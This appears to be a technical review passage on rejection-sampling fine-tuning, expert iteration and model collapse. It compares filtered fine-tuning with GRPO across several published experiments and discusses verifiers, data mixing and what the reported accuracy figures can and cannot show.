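*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how filtering limits accumulated noise in linear regression, where the model is a set of estimated coefficients. In each round, the model generates noisy answers, a verifier accepts those close enough to its own estimate, and the next model is fitted to the accepted answers. In the paper's bound, each round multiplies the model's squared distance from the verifier's estimate by a factor ρ², below 1, and then adds sampling noise proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of accepted examples.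 With ρ = 0.9 and a constant n, the accumulated noise is at most about 5.3 times the noise from a single round. Without a verifier, ρ is 1, so after 50 rounds the accumulated noise is 50 times that of a single round.

As n grows, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which may differ from the truth. A slightly biased verifier can therefore improve the model at first and make it worse later. The researchers also retrained an image generator 40 times on its own handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images and keeping the most realistic 10% for each digit. With a strong verifier, the generator's distance from real images, on a standard measure, fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and without a filter the digits degraded severely.

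The new information in this process comes from the verifier. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study training without an outside verifier in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. An exact update then raises every answer's probability to a fixed power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over rounds, but the model becomes more confident in its most likely answer, which may be wrong.

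A verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) is another regression study, in which the verifier accepts an answer if its true error is below a threshold. The initial error shrinks geometrically over rounds when the threshold is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, but can't shrink quickly when the threshold is large. However, a smaller threshold leaves fewer examples, and if training updates only some of the parameters, tightening it too far increases the error again. Too little variation in the answers is also a problem, because the filter then mostly selects questions the model already answers well.

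Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spend Wisely* that the number of examples should grow from round to round. They consider one gradient step per round on samples kept with probability equal to their reward. If every round keeps the same number of samples, n, then with probability at least 1/4 the final reward falls short of the best by at least a constant divided by √n, however many rounds there are. Increasing the number of samples each round removes this shortfall, and increasing it exponentially at a suitable rate removes the shortfall exponentially fast. Later rounds correct early errors, so accuracy matters most in the last rounds.

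That advice conflicts with the need to preserve rare actions, which requires large samples at the start. Yang and colleagues derive the best schedule for an example in which the model is a bell curve of fixed width whose center moves, so no output can disappear permanently. A language model can lose a method in the first round, and more data in later rounds won't recover it.

### Mixing in original data

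*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a public version of the same loop. Users of an image generator choose their favorite from several images, the chosen images spread online, and the next generator trains on them. If users choose among very many images each time, one exact round multiplies each image's probability by e^r, where r measures how much users like it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is the k-round recursion with e^r in place of Q. The result after t rounds is the same as reinforcement learning on r with a KL penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty.

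As the procedure repeats, the average of e^r, where r is the reward, provably rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero. The final model produces only the images with the highest reward, in their original relative proportions. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", and a generator of ten kinds of image collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds. Using the classifier's confidence in any class as the reward also made the mix increasingly uneven, even though that reward didn't specify a class.

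Mixing original data into every round prevents the collapse but limits the gain. If each chosen image is picked from four, and there is one chosen image for every five originals, the KL divergence from the original data stays at or below 0.92 nats after any number of rounds. The average of e^r stays above its starting value. If the ratio of chosen images to originals is one to three or higher, the theorem gives no limit on the divergence. In the experiment with classifier confidence, one chosen image for every two real ones kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then leveled off.

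Original data gives less protection when the curator is hostile. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated which images were selected, and adding a limited amount of real data did not stop the generator from shifting toward the attackers' choices.

For pass/fail tasks, mixing in all the original attempts limits the success rate, and mixing in only the successful ones avoids this limit. Suppose π₀ writes correct answers 40% of the time and a fifth of each round's training file consists of its unfiltered attempts. Even with exact fitting, the success rate can't exceed 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8, or 0.88. If that fifth consists of original successes instead, the success rate is still 1, and a less common multiplication method that made up a quarter of those successes keeps a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%.

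When outcomes depend on luck, keeping even the original successes in the training data lowers the success rate that repeated rounds can reach. In the two-server example, a fifth of the original successes used server B. If original successes make up a fifth of every training file, then over repeated exact rounds the model levels off at choosing server A 95% of the time, for a success rate of 0.77 instead of 0.80.

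Developers can also keep the old data in the file and add each round's new data to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this accumulation from replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output and the distribution eventually collapses to a single point. Under accumulation, a method missing from the third round's samples stays in the file if it appeared in the first. Its share still shrinks as the file grows, unless the developer reserves a fixed share for the early data.

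## What rejection-sampling and expert-iteration experiments measured

Researchers have published filtered fine-tuning under several names. The versions differ in what the developer samples, what goes into the training data, and whether each round starts from the latest model or the original.

### The main methods

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which describes training a network to play the board game Hex. In each round, the current network played against itself, a slow tree search chose moves for positions from those games, and a new network learned to imitate the search. Imitation helped because the search looked ahead and found better moves than the network did alone. The method did not filter for success. Language-model researchers later used the name for repeated fine-tuning on filtered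 outputs, where an answer checker takes the place of the search.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write one answer, with its reasoning, to each training problem, and kept the correct ones. Such a model stops improving when it stops solving new problems, because its failures provide no training signal. So for each failed problem they showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They deleted the hint before training, which makes this another case of training under a different prompt from the one that generated the data. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found in preliminary tests that showing the model the answer produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

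*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "rejection-sampling fine-tuning", or RFT. Its method runs for one round and adds the model's correct solutions to human-written ones. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the highest-scoring of K answers to each prompt. It ranks answers but sets no threshold, so if all K are poor, the kept answer is poor too, and the argument for a guarantee fails at its first step. ReST fine-tunes several times on each batch of samples, raising the reward threshold each time. Singh and colleagues simplified it to a pass/fail filter and called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization.

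| Method | Samples | Keeps | Retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Search moves in self-play positions | All of them | A new network |
| STaR | One answer per problem | Correct answers, plus reasoning written with a hint | The original model |
| RFT | 100 answers per problem | Correct answers with distinct calculations, plus human solutions | The original model, once |
| RAFT | K answers per prompt | The highest-scoring answer | The latest model |
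| ReST | Many answers per prompt | Answers above a rising threshold, plus human answers | The latest model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 answers per problem | Up to 10 correct answers per problem | The original model |

### Early results and where they stopped

Yuan and colleagues tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on grade-school word problems. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy rose from 35.9% after training on human solutions alone to 41.7% with the model's own successes added. For the 33-billion-parameter model, accuracy barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%. The larger model solved the training problems in 89 of 100 attempts, so the filter had few failures to remove. Its correct solutions contained 2.8 distinct calculations per problem, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Pooling successes from several models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%.

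In the ReST-EM experiments, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 41% on competition mathematics after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so sampling again from the improved model helped a little more than drawing more samples from the original. On introductory programming problems, the second round lowered the test score, although success on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the programming set had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for mathematics. An exact round can't lower the success rate on the prompts it covers, but that guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, where this drop occurred.

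In a comparison on programming, restarting from the original model each round and continuing from the latest model gave similar scores on the training task, but restarting gave substantially higher scores on a separate task, the HumanEval problems.

### A controlled test on a counting task

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared RFT with reinforcement learning on a task that meets two of the guarantee's premises almost by design. The outcome depends only on the text the model writes, and a program checks the answer by comparing one integer with the correct one. A typical problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the lower median, which is 652. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

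Chaudhry sorted problems by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right: six or more for easy, two to five for medium, and one or none for hard. There were three sets of training prompts:

- Easy: 100 easy problems.
- Mixed: 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- Curated: the 73 problems in the mixed set that the model solved at least once but not every time.

For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them for several passes. To rule out a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry chose the settings by searching 27 combinations of prompt set, learning rate and number of passes. The search had to start again because the first recipe left the token that ends an answer out of the loss. Although every training example was correct under that recipe, as many as 36% of validation answers ran into the length limit, which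 counts as failure.

The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get a value of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers it for those with negative values. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the prompt has no effect. GRPO used the same prompts and checker as RFT, with one standard recipe and no tuning. On the easy and mixed sets, it also sampled the same total number of answers, 19,200.

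The table shows results, in percent, on new problems of the same kind. Each trained row is an average over three runs with different random seeds, except for the two control rewards. The last column covers only the first 100 of the 300 test problems.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
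| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

The sampled scores are the most relevant to the guarantee because the theorems assume sampling. Claim (a), the support restriction, fails by a wide margin, since the models still got nearly half of their sampled answers wrong after one round of fine-tuning on only correct answers. Claim (c), the comparison with the starting policy, holds on average in all three cases because every score is above 42.5%.

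The floor in claim (b), c · exp(δ), also puts an upper limit on the likelihood gain δ when the success rates before and after training are known. Chaudhry did not report δ, but the success rate rose from 42.5% to 54.4%, so δ on fresh successes was at most ln(54.4/42.5), or about 0.25 nats per answer, apart from sampling error. A perfect fit would gain 0.86 nats on a prompt with a 42.5% success rate. The fit to new problems was therefore far from exact, even with the best settings from the search.

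RFT barely changed accuracy under greedy decoding. The model trained on easy problems scored 1.4 points below the untrained one, which would violate claim (c) for a system that decodes greedily. But the difference is about four problems out of 300, and running the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

Some of the rise in sampled accuracy may come from formatting. RFT models reached the length limit less often and stated a clear final answer more often. A control run of GRPO that rewarded any answer in the right format, correct or not, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, more than any version of RFT, while greedy accuracy fell. This makes no difference to the guarantee, because a missing answer fails the checker just as a wrong one does, but it matters a good deal to a developer who wants a model that reasons better.

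#### Where the hard problems went

Only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers in the mixed set came from hard prompts, about 7%, although hard prompts made up a third of the set. Five of the 100 prompts had no kept answers. On the 100 hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0% with greedy decoding, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from these problems. GRPO draws eight new answers every time it uses a prompt, so hard prompts don't become underrepresented in its data in the same way, and more of them produce successes as the model improves.

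Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per prompt, the usual remedy for this imbalance, might narrow the gap, but did not test this. Restricting RFT to the curated prompts did not help. Greedy accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, a difference only slightly larger than the variation between machines. Chaudhry had predicted that the restriction would recover most of GRPO's advantage, on the theory that GRPO works mainly by ignoring prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

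Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points (about 30%) that separated RFT from GRPO on the curated prompts. That gain is close to the variation between machines, and the repeated version took more training steps. GRPO learns from failures, draws new samples 300 times, and uses a higher learning rate, and these differences could account for the rest of the gap.

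GRPO's lead on the test problems is more secure. Its models produce longer answers and reach the length limit more often, but GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points even if every RFT answer that reached the limit were counted as correct and every such GRPO answer as wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers reached the limit, too many to draw a conclusion.

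Both methods made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, but neither increased the number of problems it could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98 of 100, slightly more than any trained model, though the differences are within the uncertainty of a 100-problem sample. In contrast, Singh and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with ReST-EM solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tried.

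### A comparison that found almost no gap

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that RAFT, which trains only on successes, came close to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and averaged sampled accuracy over three tests. Before this training, the model scored 23.6%. RAFT raised the score to 52.3% and GRPO to 56.3%. RAFT++, a variant that weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling and clips the weight, reached 56.1%. Without clipping, RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT, which is consistent with the instability of such weights.

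At each iteration, Xiong and colleagues took 1,024 problems and sampled four answers to each from the current model. They had about 860,000 problems, enough for 840 iterations without a repeat. Chaudhry's RFT models trained for 1,664 to 6,920 steps on a single set of samples for at most 100 problems, which gave them far more opportunity to memorize.

Frequent sampling also makes the two methods more alike. A single gradient step on fresh successes is a REINFORCE step, so RAFT with constant resampling is close to reinforcement learning. RFT on one batch from the untrained model has a fixed target, that model's π₊. Chaudhry's three-round experiment falls between these cases and recovered part of the gap, which fits this explanation. Chaudhry did not test the explanation directly by resampling at every step on the same 100 prompts.

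RAFT++, which learns only from successes, improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came as the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell low. Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped producing varied solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily, kept the entropy steadier and improved later results.

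To find out why GRPO performs well, the researchers also added its features one at a time to a plain version of REINFORCE that gives wrong answers a reward of −1. Most of the improvement came from dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. Filtered fine-tuning automatically drops prompts with no correct answers, which may be part of why it does so well here. With a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, scored 25.9%, while plain REINFORCE, which also trains on wrong ones, scored 24.2%.

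### Agents and the use of failed attempts

When an agent takes dozens of steps, filtering on the final result discards many useful actions along with the harmful ones. JetBrains Research examined 20 failed attempts at software tasks by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. It then had another language model label the steps in each failed attempt. During training, steps labeled as mistakes stayed in the context but contributed nothing to the loss, so the coding model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

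| Training data | Software issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 27.7 |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed, mistakes left out of the loss | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, mistakes left out of the loss | 32.2 |

Each figure averages seven runs. Adding the usable parts of failures to the successes raised the score by 1.3 points, whereas adding the same failures without labels lowered it by 2.4. None of the figures tests claim (c), because π₀ here is the stronger teacher that generated the attempts.

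*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole failed answers in mathematics. It gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.2, and weights each answer's term in the loss by its reward. This fails badly with the ordinary log-loss. If p is the probability the model assigns to a wrong answer, that answer's term is 0.2 · log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making wrong answers ever less likely, and the gradient with respect to p grows as 0.2/p. *RIFT* keeps the logarithm for correct answers but replaces log p with p for wrong ones, so their term never falls below zero and its slope is constant.

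The change also suits the reward bounds discussed earlier. The lower bound on expected reward uses the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x. Multiplying this inequality by a negative reward reverses it, so the logarithm gives a lower bound only for answers with positive rewards.

Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score over seven tests rose from 29.0% to 45.8% with RFT and 48.7% with RIFT. RIFT also used a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the difference between the two methods. On one of the seven tests, the 2024 AIME, RFT scored 11.2%, below the untrained model's 12.1%. That is a difference of two correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems), so it could easily be chance. But the average gain of 17 points doesn't rule out a real loss on that test.

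### Why reinforcement learning may do better

Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation is puzzling in one common case, when a model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. A developer can train the model directly on those preferences, or can first train a reward model to predict them and then use it to score the model's new answers. The second route uses no extra information from people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

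In practice, sampling new answers and scoring them with a reward model worked clearly better on summarizing posts than training only on the existing data, even with the same data, starting model and optimizer. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this advantage. Adding prompts hardly helped, and the advantage remained when they trained the reward model on a narrower set of data.

The explanation not ruled out is that judging is often easier to learn than producing. An agent can judge a route through a maze if it knows where the walls and the exit are, but to walk the route it must know which way to turn at every junction. Training a good judge can therefore take less data than training a good producer. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that a simple judge rates highly.

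This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing, and Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. One asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. The other scored summaries by their word overlap with a specific human-written summary, so a judge would have to know the text a good writer would produce. The advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point on the first task and disappeared on the second.

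Their experiments used human or model preferences, so they don't test filtered fine-tuning directly, though Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to apply. In Chaudhry's task, a program checks the answers, and it is correct from the start. RFT uses only the program's favorable verdicts on the untrained model's answers, whereas GRPO uses its verdicts on every new answer, including the new kinds of mistake the model makes as it changes. If the explanation applies here too, the gap should narrow as the number of training problems grows. Xiong and colleagues found a small gap with 860,000 problems, which is consistent with that.

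### Averages and individual prompts

None of these experiments can establish a guarantee, because each reports the average for a few trained models on a fixed set of problems. For example, RFT on the mixed set raised Chaudhry's greedy score by 2.3 points, a net gain of seven problems out of 300. The model could have solved seven new problems and lost none, or solved 27 new ones and failed 20 it had solved before. Comparing the two lists of solved problems wouldn't show which happened, because 6% to 10% of problems changed outcome when the same model ran on another machine.

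A developer needs about 200 attempts with each model on a single prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Chaudhry's sampled scores and those of Liu and colleagues use eight attempts per problem, and Xiong and colleagues used 16. Those are enough attempts to measure the average over a whole test accurately, but far too few to detect such a fall on an individual prompt.

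Results by group are the nearest substitute for a measured minimum reward. Singh and colleagues divided mathematics problems into four levels by the original model's success rate, and ReST-EM raised the average at every level, with the largest gains in the middle two. On Chaudhry's hard problems, however, at least one RFT model scored nearly six points below the untrained model.

Published scores also come from the settings that worked best. Xiong and colleagues tuned every algorithm to its best performance, and ReST-EM stops each round when the score on validation problems stops rising. A guaranteed minimum would have to hold for the other settings too. In Chaudhry's search, models trained on the same correct answers to the mixed prompts scored between 57% and 67% on 100 validation problems, depending only on the learning rate and the number of passes.
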